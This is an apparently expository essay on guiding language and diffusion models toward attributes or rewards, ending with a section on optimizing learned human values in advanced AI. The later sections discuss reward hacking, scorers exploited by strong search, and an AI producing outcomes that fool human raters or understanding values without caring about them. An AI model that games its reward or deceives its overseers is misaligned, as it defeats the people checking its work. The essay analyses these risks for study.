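The attribute model can be very small. For a topic, it is a list of words, and the rating is the logarithm of the total probability that the language model assigns to those words at the next position. For sentiment, it is a single-layer classifier.

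Dathathri and colleagues warn that the gradient alone soon leads to adversarial text, and they add two safeguards. The first is a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, on the KL divergence between the changed and the original token probabilities. The second mixes the two distributions:

final probability ∝ (changed probability)^m · (original probability)^(1 − m)

They recommend values of m between 0.8 and 0.95, which restrain the text only mildly. Suppose a token's original odds are 1 to 1,000 and the updates raise them to 1 to 1. With m = 0.9 the final odds are 1 to 2, so the token still has a one-in-three chance.

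Their ablation keeps both safeguards on, so it does not measure the effect of either one. It compares the hidden-state changes with reranking, which draws ten samples, discards repetitive ones and keeps those with the best attribute rating. Human judges assessed the attribute and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | On topic | Fluency, topic task | Requested sentiment | Fluency, sentiment task |
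|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Changed hidden states only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

The unguided model rarely wrote on the requested topic, so reranking had few on-topic samples to select from, and most of the topic control came from the hidden-state changes. For sentiment, reranking alone did as well as the hidden-state changes, and fluency did not decline.

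Perplexity, the usual automatic measure of fluency, did not reflect the damage to the text in the sentiment task. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a second language model gives each token, so predictable text has low perplexity. It was 42.1 without guidance and 41.8 with changed hidden states, although the judges' fluency rating dropped by 0.75 points.

Larger step sizes visibly degrade the text. Dathathri and colleagues steered a text beginning "The potato" toward science at several step sizes α. The text stayed readable up to α = 0.04. At 0.05 it began endlessly repeating "experiment", one of the listed science words, in the second sentence, and at 0.1 it did so within the first ten words. The threshold varies, since other science texts looped at 0.03. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens greatly reduced the repetition.

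A milder fault, the repetition of topic words, appears first and resembles oversaturated colour in images. In a sample about a pizza restaurant, steered toward the topic of space at two or three times the usual step size, one sentence uses the word "space" about ten times. The word-list rating rewards this repetition because it rises whenever a listed word becomes more likely, however many have already appeared.

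### Reweighting the next token

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, apply Bayes' rule at each position. If the prefix is the text written so far, then with a scorer weight λ the rule becomes

probability of the next token ∝ p(token | prefix) · p(attribute | prefix + token)^λ

FUDGE uses λ = 1. The following example has a vocabulary of four tokens. One of them, D, strongly signals the attribute but rarely fits at this point in the sentence.

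| Token | Base probability | Attribute probability | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 35.1% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 52.7% | 77.4% | 42.4% |
| C | 0.099 | 0.2 | 11.6% | 7.6% | 1.8% |
| D | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.6% | 9.3% | 55.4% |

At λ = 1, guidance moves probability from A to B, which fits the request better and is still a natural continuation. By λ = 5, the sampler picks D more than half the time, which is an example of the break-even condition for a rising weight.

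Yang and Klein point out that multiplying the classifier's output by a constant would be trivial, but they decline to do it because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule. They also consider only the base model's 200 most likely tokens, mainly to save computation. This cut-off protects against tokens like D. If the sampler keeps only A, B and C, B has a 95 per cent chance at λ = 5. The text stays readable but loses almost all its variety.

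*GeDi* (2020) computes the attribute probability using a language model that takes a label as input. It applies Bayes' rule to the probabilities the model assigns to the same prefix under the requested label and under the opposite one. Such models tend to classify less accurately than ordinary classifiers, so *GeDi* adds a classification loss to the usual language-modelling loss during training.

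*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the base model's probabilities by the ratio of an "expert" language model's probabilities to those of an "anti-expert". The expert models the desired kind of text, and the anti-expert models the undesired kind. The method needs only the base model's output, so small experts can steer much larger models, including GPT-3. However, as in classifier-free guidance, the ratio is unreliable for rare cases, which here are tokens with low probability under both models.

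Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with PPLM and with a cruder method that adds a fixed bonus to every word on a topic list. The human-evaluation figures for FUDGE are ranges because judges compared it with each of the other methods separately.

| Method | On topic, human | Fluency, human | Perplexity | Share of distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 16% | 4.11 | 37.1 | 0.35 |
| Fixed bonus | 49% | 2.50 | 33.8 | 0.16 |
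| PPLM | 45% | 4.05 | 43.1 | 0.35 |
| FUDGE | 74–78% | 4.16–4.30 | 40.7 | 0.34 |

The fixed bonus often produced text that only repeated the listed words. Judges gave this text by far the lowest fluency, yet its perplexity was the best in the table, because a repeated word is easy to predict. A sweep over λ for text should therefore include the share of distinct words, or of distinct two- and three-word sequences, alongside perplexity.

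### How one token spoils the text after it

A small risk at each position adds up over a long text. If every position in an 80-token text offered the same choice as the example, the chance of drawing D at least once would be 8 per cent without guidance, 37 per cent at λ = 1 and over 99.9 per cent at λ = 3.

Once D appears, it becomes part of the context for later predictions. The base model was trained on coherent text, so its predictions after a misplaced token are less reliable. Language models also tend to repeat what is already in the context. Suppose one appearance raises D's base probability from 0.001 to 0.1, while the other tokens shrink in proportion and the attribute probabilities stay the same. D's guided probability is then 39 per cent at λ = 1 and 99.3 per cent at λ = 5. The repetition soon ends at λ = 1, but at λ = 5 an average run lasts about 140 tokens.

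Once the context contains a repeated word, the base model itself is likely to repeat it again, so staying close to the base model's token probabilities no longer prevents the loop. That may be why Dathathri and colleagues had to reduce the step size or stop the updates early, even with a KL penalty and mixing.

### Judging unfinished text

A discriminator trained only on complete texts has the same weakness as a noise-unaware image scorer, since it has to rate unfinished inputs during generation. It also estimates whether the fragment already has the attribute, while guidance needs the probability that the finished text will have it. For example, it may give a low rating to the opening complaint of a review that later turns to praise.

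FUDGE deals with this in training by turning each labelled text into many examples, one for every prefix, all with the label of the complete text. The classifier can then favour words that make the attribute more likely later in the text. In one poem, the second line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have come too early, and FUDGE first produced "pretty", which put "clear" on the tenth syllable.

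FUDGE completed 44 per cent of 154 Shakespeare couplets with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending, whereas PPLM completed none correctly. The gap cannot be attributed to training on prefixes alone, because PPLM's predictors worked from the language model's last hidden layer, and Yang and Klein suspect that information about metre and rhyme is hard to extract there.

As with noisy images, even a perfect classifier of unfinished samples gives the tilted distribution only at λ = 1. Suppose one prefix always leads to texts with an attribute probability of 0.5, while another leads equally often to texts with a probability of 0 and texts with a probability of 1. Both prefixes have an attribute probability of 0.5. Guidance at λ = 5 raises this to the fifth power, so both get the same factor. The tilted distribution instead uses the average fifth power over finished texts, which is 0.03 for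 the first prefix and 0.5 for the second.

### Classifier-free guidance for language models

*Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt as the condition. At each position the model runs once with the prompt and once without it. As in image guidance, the sampler adds γ times each token's log-probability with the prompt to 1 − γ times its log-probability without it. It then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one.

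Guidance needs no retraining when applied to language models, because any language model can continue a text whose beginning is missing, whereas image models need special training to work without a label.

At γ = 1.5, the method raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, from 73.6 to 81.3 per cent. Sanchez and colleagues describe the gains across nine benchmarks as consistent, with two exceptions, but in their tables all four LLaMA models also lost accuracy on TriviaQA and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

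HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, shows more clearly where quality falls. A task counts as solved if at least one of k generated programs passes its tests. The table shows results for CodeGen-350M, a small code-generation model.

| γ | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 17.3% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
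| 2.0 | 8.6% | 14.6% | 17.6% |

A weight of γ = 1.1 works best with one attempt per task, but with 100 attempts every weight above 1 does worse than no guidance, because the samples have become too alike to solve the harder tasks by luck. This matches the loss of recall in guided image generation. The paper also reports identical results for a 2B and a 6B model, which is almost certainly a copying error. In those results, the one-attempt success rate peaks at γ = 1.5 and falls clearly below the unguided rate at γ = 2.

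On arithmetic problems, low guidance weights helped models finish their step-by-step reasoning with a usable answer, and accuracy rose. At high weights, nearly all answers still had the right form, but more of them were wrong. Checks for repetition or broken grammar would miss this degradation.

Guidance worked at a higher weight in chatbots. Sanchez and colleagues used the chatbot's default instruction in place of the missing prompt, so that guidance amplified only the difference between the default and a changed instruction, such as to write a sad response. At γ = 3, people preferred the guided answer for following the instruction 75 per cent of the time. Relevance to the user's question fell only from γ = 4 upward. The larger weight was probably safe because the two prompts differ by only a few words. The study collected 611 votes over six weights, or about 100 per weight if they were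 evenly spread, so the exact peak is uncertain.

Sanchez and colleagues also listed the tokens that guidance encouraged most at each position for the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France". At several positions, the top five were all variants of "dragon". The difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions measures relevance to the prompt but carries little information about grammar, which has to come from the conditional prediction. A high weight on that difference therefore favours the prompt's keywords even where they don't fit grammatically.

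Contrasting two predictions can also reduce repetition if the weaker one repeats more. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) steers away from a weaker "amateur" predictor, much as autoguidance does for images. On Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, the method cut the rate of repeated four-token sequences from 35.8 to 20.4 per cent. As with autoguidance, the contrast does harm when the amateur's predictions are poorly aligned with the stronger model's.

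### Reward-guided decoding

Reward-guided decoding replaces the attribute probability with a reward model's rating r. RAD (Reward-Augmented Decoding, 2023) and ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, 2024) compute, for the most likely next tokens,

token score = log p(token | prefix) + λ · r(prefix + token)

The break-even condition applies here to single tokens, so restricting the choice to likely ones again limits the damage at any one position.

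RAD trains its reward model to predict the final rating from every prefix, as FUDGE does with its classifier, whereas ARGS uses a reward model for complete responses. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) explains that a reward model's rating depends partly on how well formed the text is, so a response that stops in the middle of a word can score lower than a worse one that happens to stop at the end of a word. Scoring only at the ends of sentences would avoid this problem but would make guidance less frequent.

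That method steers models that answer questions about images. It generates several partial responses, keeps the best and continues from there, using the rating

w · (reward for avoiding invented objects) + (1 − w) · (reward for mentioning the objects present)

Here w sets the balance between two goals rather than the strength of guidance. Either reward is easy to exploit alone, because a description can avoid inventing things by naming nothing, or avoid omissions by naming everything.

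*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) presents a method that searches over the activations from which the model computes its logits. The method uses importance sampling, which draws candidates from one distribution and weights them to represent another, so it can use the reward model's ratings without its gradient.

### Masked diffusion language models

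Some newer language models generate text by diffusion. In masked diffusion, training replaces random tokens with a mask symbol, and the network learns to restore them. Sampling starts with every position masked and fills them in any order, often several at a time.

He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, derived what classifier-free guidance does here when the network's predictions are exact. With a single token, guidance samples the tilted distribution exactly at every weight. With two tokens it generally does not once γ exceeds 1. The sampled probability of a pair (x₁, x₂) is its tilted probability multiplied by a factor proportional to

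1/c(x₁) + 1/d(x₂)

The quantity c(x₁) is the sum of the tilted values of all pairs that begin with x₁, divided by the tilted value of x₁ alone. The quantity d(x₂) is the counterpart for the second token.

Guiding one word at a time can give a different distribution from guiding whole texts. Suppose half the texts that fit a request are "red rose" and half are "blue sky". In all text, "red rose" makes up 10 per cent, "blue sky" 50, "red sky" 20 and "blue rose" 20. At γ = 3, the tilted distribution gives "red rose" 96 per cent. But the sampler fills one position first, and guidance at that step compares only single words. "Red" makes up 30 per cent of all first words, so it is less distinctive of the request than the full phrase, and the guided sampler picks it 84 per cent of the time. The first word then determines the second, so "red rose" also gets 84 per cent. The result is the same if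 the sampler starts with the second position.

Guidance has no effect if no other class uses the requested class's tokens in the same positions. Where classes overlap, raising the guidance weight removes the texts they share, and in the limit only texts unique to the requested class remain.

A high weight also compresses the sampling into a short time. Suppose two tokens fit a request equally well and make up 10 and 50 per cent of all text. At the point where an unguided sampler has a 50 per cent chance of still having the position masked, the chance with guidance at γ = 3 is only 0.012 per cent. He and colleagues found that their 50-step sampler deviated from the theory at large weights, and they suspect this sudden transition is the cause. More steps might reduce this deviation but would not bring the result closer to the tilted distribution. The exact formulas cover only one and two tokens,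 and other versions of discrete guidance may behave differently.

Tests on full texts show that fluency falls at high weights. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) measured the perplexity of 64-token texts on seven control tasks at different guidance weights w, where w = 0 means no guidance. Perplexity was lowest at w = 0.5 on all seven tasks, falling from 84 to 31 for sentiment and from 255 to 121 for text length. It rose again above about w = 1, and at w = 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum. Control success also declined at high weights on most tasks because the texts overshot the target. The early fall in perplexity could partly reflect simpler or more repetitive text, but the later rise, together with lower success, is good evidence that high weights damage the text.

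Reward guidance degrades these models in a similar way. At a masked position the network outputs a probability for each possible token, but a reward model takes real tokens as input. One way to get a gradient is to give the reward model the probability-weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. When the probability is spread over many tokens, that average resembles no real token, just as a blurry denoised estimate resembles no clean image. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) therefore relies less on the average in those cases. Reversing that rule consistently gave worse results.

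The experiments varied the number of gradient updates from one to five and used three sizes of the same reward model. More updates raised the reward, but beyond some point they led to reward hacking, in which the reward rises because of flaws in the reward model. That point differed between datasets, but the main experiments always used three updates. A larger reward model did not eliminate reward hacking.

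*FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) reduces the computation needed for such guidance by computing the reward gradient once and reusing it for several tokens. If the model becomes uncertain about a token once the others are in place, the method postpones that token. This made generation up to 4.4 times faster than guiding one token at a time, with similar quality. Postponement also addresses the problem of misplaced tokens, because it keeps an uncertain choice out of the context until more of the text is there.

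The weight can also change during generation. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) trains a controller to set it, rewarding both success at the task and fluency. Accuracy at turning positive text negative was at least 99.4 per cent in every setting, so rewarding fluency more worked best. Accuracy in the opposite direction was only 35 to 40 per cent, and the controller did better when success was rewarded more, which pushed it toward stronger guidance.

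## What degraded samples show about optimizing learned values

Human values are hard to write down, so one proposal for advanced AI is to learn them from examples, as a preference scorer learns taste, and have the AI choose whatever the learned model rates highly. Guided generation does this on a small scale, and both supporters and critics of the proposal have cited image models.

### The dispute over faces

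Early writers on AI safety, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued that human values are fragile, so an AI whose goals left out just one of them could produce a worthless future. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on adversarial patterns and AI safety, gives boredom as an example. A powerful agent that valued experience but had nothing like boredom would presumably fill the universe with repetitions of its best experience.

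In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions this by comparing values to faces. Faces could also be called fragile, she writes, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet models that learn to imitate faces do not make that kind of error, and she links to a collection of computer-generated portraits as evidence. If these models can learn everything important about faces, other models might be able to do the same for values.

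Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, answered on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that he accepted AI can work out what a face is, but objected that the most face-like thing possible, as rated by the AI, would not look much like a human face. He called this one of many objections, including whether anyone can aim an AI at the human concept at all.

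"Most face-like" has two meanings here, and the debate that followed was partly about which one matters. It can mean the most probable output of a face generator. One participant set the starting noise of StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on faces, to zero and got a normal face. This doesn't happen with every generator. Pfrommer and colleagues got flat or striped pictures from zero noise on some diffusion models. The most probable output is also rarely what anyone wants. Another participant pointed out that the most probable text under a language model may be one word repeated to the end.

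Soares seems to have meant the image that a face classifier rates highest, so the question is about scorers rather than generators. A face generator only has to be accurate on the faces it usually makes, but a scorer that guides a search has to be accurate on whatever the search finds, and a strong search finds unusual images. A model can therefore imitate faces very well without containing a scorer that stays accurate under such a search.

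*Ironing Out the Squiggles* accepts both points. Diffusion models learn that faces have nostrils, and language models learn the order of English adjectives, without being told, so failure from leaving one thing out now seems less likely. But a function that is right about almost all natural inputs is still unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones. Some of Grace's defenders replied that she never claimed scorers were robust, and that a safe AI might not need a scorer that withstands every attack.

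### Does the prior solve the problem?

Defenders of diffusion models said that Soares's challenge described an outdated method. DeepDream, a Google program from 2015, changed images to increase a classifier's activations, which filled them with eyes and animal parts. A classifier learns to tell categories apart, but not which images are realistic. A guided diffusion model combines the classifier with a prior that has learned this. Improving the prior makes the images more realistic, and improving the classifier makes them fit the request better. On this view, images turn garish only when the guidance weight is set too high, which no sensible user would do.

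The distinction between a better model and a higher weight is sound. Karras and colleagues, for instance, improved samples by correcting a model's errors without pushing the samples harder toward the request. But someone who wants better results than the prior usually produces has to raise the weight or otherwise select harder, so calling the weight a bad setting does not remove the difficulty.

The main critic in the debate agreed that the prior keeps images realistic, and compared it to a KL penalty in language model training. He objected that it does this by trading quality for typicality. He thought little quality is lost with faces because they are common in the training data. He predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would be very hard or impossible to guide to good faces. He also expected most good futures to look strange from today's perspective,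 so a planner that stays close to what is typical could not reach them.

How well the prior protects against samples that merely fool the scorer depends on how common good samples are compared with them, so the prior might stop helping when good samples are rare. Suppose a model produces a face in one sample out of a hundred, and one sample in a million contains no face but is rated as highly as a face. If guidance keeps only the highly rated samples, 99.99 per cent of them are faces. Now suppose a model trained without faces produces one in ten billion samples, while the misleading images are as common as before. With the same scorer, only 0.01 per cent of the highly rated samples are faces.

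An image with prior probability zero keeps probability zero at every weight, because the tilted distribution multiplies each image's prior probability by a positive factor. Real networks seldom give an image a probability of exactly zero, and they can combine parts of what they have learned. A model trained without human faces might still produce one by drawing on monkeys, statues or cartoons. The prediction therefore depends on how far a network generalizes, which only an experiment can determine.

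No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction directly. The nearest result is in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*. Its steering methods did far worse on four bird species, three of them absent from the diffusion model's training classes, than on four ImageNet classes. The drop fits the prediction, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of missing training data, because the bird species differ from one another in much finer details than the ImageNet classes do, and the model had been trained on many other birds.

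To test this properly, experimenters would train two otherwise identical diffusion models, one on a full dataset and one on the same dataset with all faces removed, including those in drawings and on masks and statues. Both models would use the same noise-aware face scorer, which could be trained on faces because the prediction is about the prior. Experimenters would then sweep λ on both models and ask people to judge the results. Repeating the test with some other category removed would show whether faces are unusually hard. Failure on the model trained without faces would support the critic only if the scorer worked well on the other model.

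### Retraining the prior

In response to the typicality objection, the defenders argued that a planning system can retrain its generator on its own results, so that plans which were once unusual become typical. People, after all, manage to plan for strange futures. The scorer can be retrained along with the generator, and it would be odd to assume that developers would improve only one of them.

The formula for the tilted distribution shows how much depends on that last step. Suppose the sampler tilts the prior at λ = 1, the developers train a new prior on the samples, and they then guide this new prior with the same scorer at λ = 1. The second result is

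p(x) · exp(r(x)) · exp(r(x)) / Z = p(x) · exp(2 r(x)) / Z

Two rounds at λ = 1 thus have the same effect as one round at λ = 2. After k rounds, the samples come from the original prior tilted at λ = k, even though no round used a weight above 1. In the earlier example, where a bad region was a billion times rarer than a good one but scored 5 points higher, the bad region would supply 0.3 per cent of samples after three rounds and 98.6 per cent after five.

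The defenders' answer, retraining the scorer, can break this pattern if people label the new samples correctly before the next round. In the example, they would have to notice three bad images in a thousand after the third round, because the fourth would raise the share to a third of the images. Both sides recognized that the labels had to be correct and timely, and much of their later argument was about whether people could supply such labels for plans and outcomes.

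### Errors that random tests miss

The critic's case requires scorers to have errors that a search finds but ordinary tests miss. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that shows this in a very simple setting. A network learned to tell which of two spheres a point was on, where the spheres had the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million random ones. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes wrong, so it misclassified some points on the spheres.

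A simple numerical example shows how both can be true. Each point has 500 coordinates. The classifier multiplies the square of each coordinate by a coefficient, adds the results, and labels the point "outer sphere" if the total exceeds 1. With every coefficient at 0.8, the classifier is always right, because the total is 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one. Suppose instead that training sets half the coefficients to 0.4 and half to 1.2.

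A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so its total is still about 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.025. An error requires a total at least eight standard deviations above the average, which no realistic number of random tests would find. A search can easily find one by shifting length into the coordinates with the larger coefficient until they hold three quarters of the squared length. Although errors are extremely rare, every ordinary point has some nearby, because this shift moves a typical inner point by only 0.26, while two random inner points are about 1.41 apart.

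Some such errors come from patterns that carry real information about the classes, although people do not notice it, rather than from accidents of training. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed this by adding adversarial patterns to photographs so that a classifier assigned them to the wrong classes. They then trained a new classifier only on the altered photographs, labelled with those wrong classes, and it performed well on unaltered ones. Collecting more ordinary photographs would not teach a network to ignore these patterns, because they help it classify such photographs.

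These experiments show that search can exploit classifiers, but they searched directly, with no generative prior. The evidence that guidance also exploits scorers comes from tests with held-out measures. In some of these tests, Universal Guidance raised the ImageReward score while the scores on all independent measures fell.

### Can training remove the errors?

Aleksander Madry and colleagues formulated a remedy, adversarial training, in which the network learns from the worst altered version of each image:

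minimize over θ: average of [ maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ of size at most ε ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is an image, y is its correct label and ε is the largest change allowed to the image. The inner step searches for the change that increases the loss most, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce that loss. This usually requires a larger network than ordinary training.

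On handwritten digits, the trained network kept most of its accuracy until the changes were large enough to mean something to a person. The search turned a 9 into a 7 or a 4 by deleting part of the loop, and an 8 into a 3 by removing strokes on the left. Some speckle remained in the altered images. Madry and colleagues warned that other kinds of attack could still succeed.

Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained networks to resist changes to photographs of size up to 10, then searched for changes of size up to 30 that altered how the networks classified them. Two ordinary ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure. The altered photographs also changed what people reported seeing when they viewed them for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of size 30 had no such effect. The search found changes that affect human vision, which is roughly the result Soares doubted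 anyone would see.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* uses this result to revisit a disagreement from 2018. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and did not think more computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed that classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data, and that adversarial training would probably work with enough of each. The essay treats the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues as a clue that Christiano was right, but says it may be too early to tell.

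That reading is fair, but the test covered only limited changes to existing photographs. A guided sampler starts from noise and has no such limit. Using a robust classifier to guide a sampler on CIFAR-10 barely improved FID, although the comparison did not measure whether the images still fooled any classifier.

Adversarial training is also harder to apply to values. A reader replying to the essay points out that the training needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for each attacked example. With photographs, developers assume that a slightly altered picture of a bird still shows a bird. There is no comparable rule for which changes to a plan leave its value unchanged, and a search over plans could lead to any plan. Asking people for labels is slow, and the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that a search can find weak points in human judgment.

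### Mistakes that look natural

A prior removes speckle because speckle is rare in photographs. It does much less against content that is common in photographs but that the scorer scores wrongly. Research on image classifiers has found many such cases. For example, a network trained to recognize hummingbirds from pictures taken at garden feeders may label a feeder without a bird "hummingbird".

Suppose pictures of empty feeders are 20 times rarer than pictures of hummingbirds, and the classifier gives them a 0.98 probability of showing a hummingbird, compared with 0.6 for a typical hummingbird picture. By the break-even condition, the feeders outnumber the birds once λ exceeds log 20 / log(0.98/0.6), or about 6. Speckled images that score as well as the feeders but are a billion times rarer than the hummingbird pictures would outnumber the birds only once λ exceeded about 42. Between those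 two weights, most samples would be sharp, realistic pictures of empty feeders.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) used this property deliberately by guiding Stable Diffusion with signals from the classifiers being studied. One signal was the activation of a single unit, which shows what the unit responds to. Another was the disagreement between two classifiers, which leads the sampler to images that one of them systematically gets wrong. Because the prior keeps the images realistic, a person can look at them and see what the mistake is. The method exposed spurious features, which often accompany a class without belonging to it, and systematic errors in classifiers based on CLIP.

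This is good evidence that a prior leaves mistaken concepts in place. It doesn't show how often ordinary guidance runs into them, because Augustin and colleagues deliberately searched for errors, which ordinary users don't do. *NatADiff*, which also steered samples toward wrong answers on purpose, found that images that naturally fool classifiers often contain elements of the wrong class. Its own images also fooled other classifiers, and did so more often than images from earlier methods. A held-out scorer can share this kind of mistake, so agreement between two scorers is weaker evidence here than it is with speckle.

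One of the defenders made a similar distinction for planning. He compared a grotesque face to an unrealistic plan, which fails, and the dangerous case to an extremely realistic picture of a corpse when someone asked for a happy child. He blamed the dangerous case on a scorer too weak to tell good outcomes from bad ones and expected better scorers to fix it. The *DiG-IN* results support his description of the danger. They also mean that clean-looking samples are poor evidence that a scorer has the right concept.

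### Scorer or search?

A search against a scorer can produce nonsense only if the scorer rates some nonsense highly, but the search method also affects whether the search finds it. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) produced coherent images from CLIP without a generative model. Changing pixels directly to raise CLIP's rating normally produces an adversarial pattern. Fort and Whitaker instead built the image as a sum of layers at many resolutions, from a single pixel stretched over the whole image up to 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together.

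The gradient for a coarse layer is the sum of the gradients for all the pixels it covers. The coarsest layer covers 50,176 pixels. If the pixels' gradients agree in sign, their sum is 50,176 times a single pixel's gradient. If their signs are random, the sum is typically only about 224 times a single pixel's gradient, since 224 is the square root of 50,176. The coarse layers therefore respond to broad changes of colour and shape and are largely unaffected by speckle. The finished pictures also have about the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs.

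The result weakens the claim, made on both sides of the dispute over faces, that a classifier contains no information about what a realistic image looks like. CLIP evidently contains much of that information, but an ordinary pixel search fails to bring it out. The speckled images still exist, however, and CLIP still gives them high scores. Fort and Whitaker's search avoids them because its layers favour natural-looking changes and so act as a simple prior. A stronger search, or one free to use only the finest layer, would presumably find the speckle again.

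Much of the damage in guided images has causes other than a scorer's mistakes. Classifier-free guidance uses no external scorer and still oversaturates colours. Samplers can also overshoot when the scorer is simple and correct, because they apply it to a single guess at the outcome.

Comparing the guiding rating before and after guidance helps to show whether the scorer or the sampler caused the degradation. With Universal Guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rating rose as the images got worse, so the sampler had found images that the scorer overrated. With one-guess guidance toward a legible neon sign on FLUX.1, the rating fell below that of the unguided images, so the failure came from the sampler. Only the first kind of failure is evidence about the danger of optimizing learned values. A collection of garish images usually includes both kinds, and one cannot tell them apart without the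 ratings.

### Designs that a laboratory can check

Human taste is the final standard for pictures, and the scorers were trained to imitate it. Molecules and proteins offer a cleaner test. A designer guides a diffusion model with a network that predicts some property, such as how strongly an antibody binds to its target, and a laboratory can then make the antibody and measure how strongly it binds.

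In *Protein Design with Guided Discrete Diffusion*, Gruver, Stanton and colleagues (2023) guided changes to antibodies toward higher yield and stronger binding, and limited how far each design could move from its starting point. In exploratory laboratory tests, cells produced 99 per cent of the designs, and 40 per cent bound to their targets. Guidance with a learned scorer can therefore produce designs that succeed when tested. However, the limits kept the designs close to known antibodies, where the scorer had relevant data and where, according to the typicality objection, guidance should work.

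In *Context-Guided Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Molecular and Protein Design*, Klarner, Rudner and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case of designs outside the labelled data, where the most valuable designs often lie but a predictor may be confidently wrong. They added unlabelled molecules to the predictor's training and penalized confident predictions on those unlike any labelled example. This makes guidance less likely to follow high ratings that the data do not support. The method improved designs for small molecules, materials and proteins.

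The improvement came from changing the scorer but not the diffusion model, which suggests that scorer errors had been limiting the results. It also counts against the strongest version of the typicality objection, since guidance did better outside the labelled data once the scores there were more cautious. But these evaluations used computed properties, such as docking scores, which are a program's estimates of how well a molecule fits a protein. A docking program is more independent than another network trained on the same ratings, but a design can exploit its errors too.

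### Where the comparison with values breaks down

People recognise faces almost perfectly and largely agree about them, but they are much worse at judging whether a plan will turn out well. The critic argued that even an army of perfect human labellers would not be enough, because an AI searching for outcomes they approve of could find ones that look good but are not. His opponent proposed testing the AI in closed simulations to prevent deception. In image guidance, a human rater can catch flaws that every automatic scorer misses. If the raters are wrong about outcomes, the test protocol has no other way to catch the error.

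A user can also throw away a bad image, but an action may have effects that nobody can reverse. Selecting from many samples is therefore much safer for images than for actions, unless someone can evaluate the actions before carrying them out.

Planning adds a source of error that image generation lacks, because a plan is good only if the planner's model of the world predicts its results correctly. A search can exploit mistakes in those predictions as well as in the scorer. Some planners use diffusion, and one defender noted that a higher guidance weight gives them higher-rated but less realistic plans. Another participant objected that diffusion planners search far less effectively than tree search, which explores many sequences of actions and is better at finding rare, valuable ones. Tree search also runs into errors in learned world models more readily. Evidence from diffusion samplers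 may therefore understate the errors that a stronger planner would find.

Staying close to typical behaviour may not be safe either. Image priors exclude nightmarish pictures because photographs rarely look like that, and a prior over human actions would likewise exclude only what people rarely do. One participant pointed out that a person might well try to build a powerful AI that maximizes some score, so such a prior would give that action a fairly high probability.

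Finally, guided sampling gives no evidence about whether a trained AI would adopt a learned model of human values as its own goal, because a sampler follows whatever scorer its user attaches. Several people in the debate insisted that this had always been the main worry, and that a capable AI would understand human values without caring about them. Others quoted a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky described the real problem as communicating categories such as "good", which training data cannot fully specify. Success at learning faces is relevant to that communication problem.
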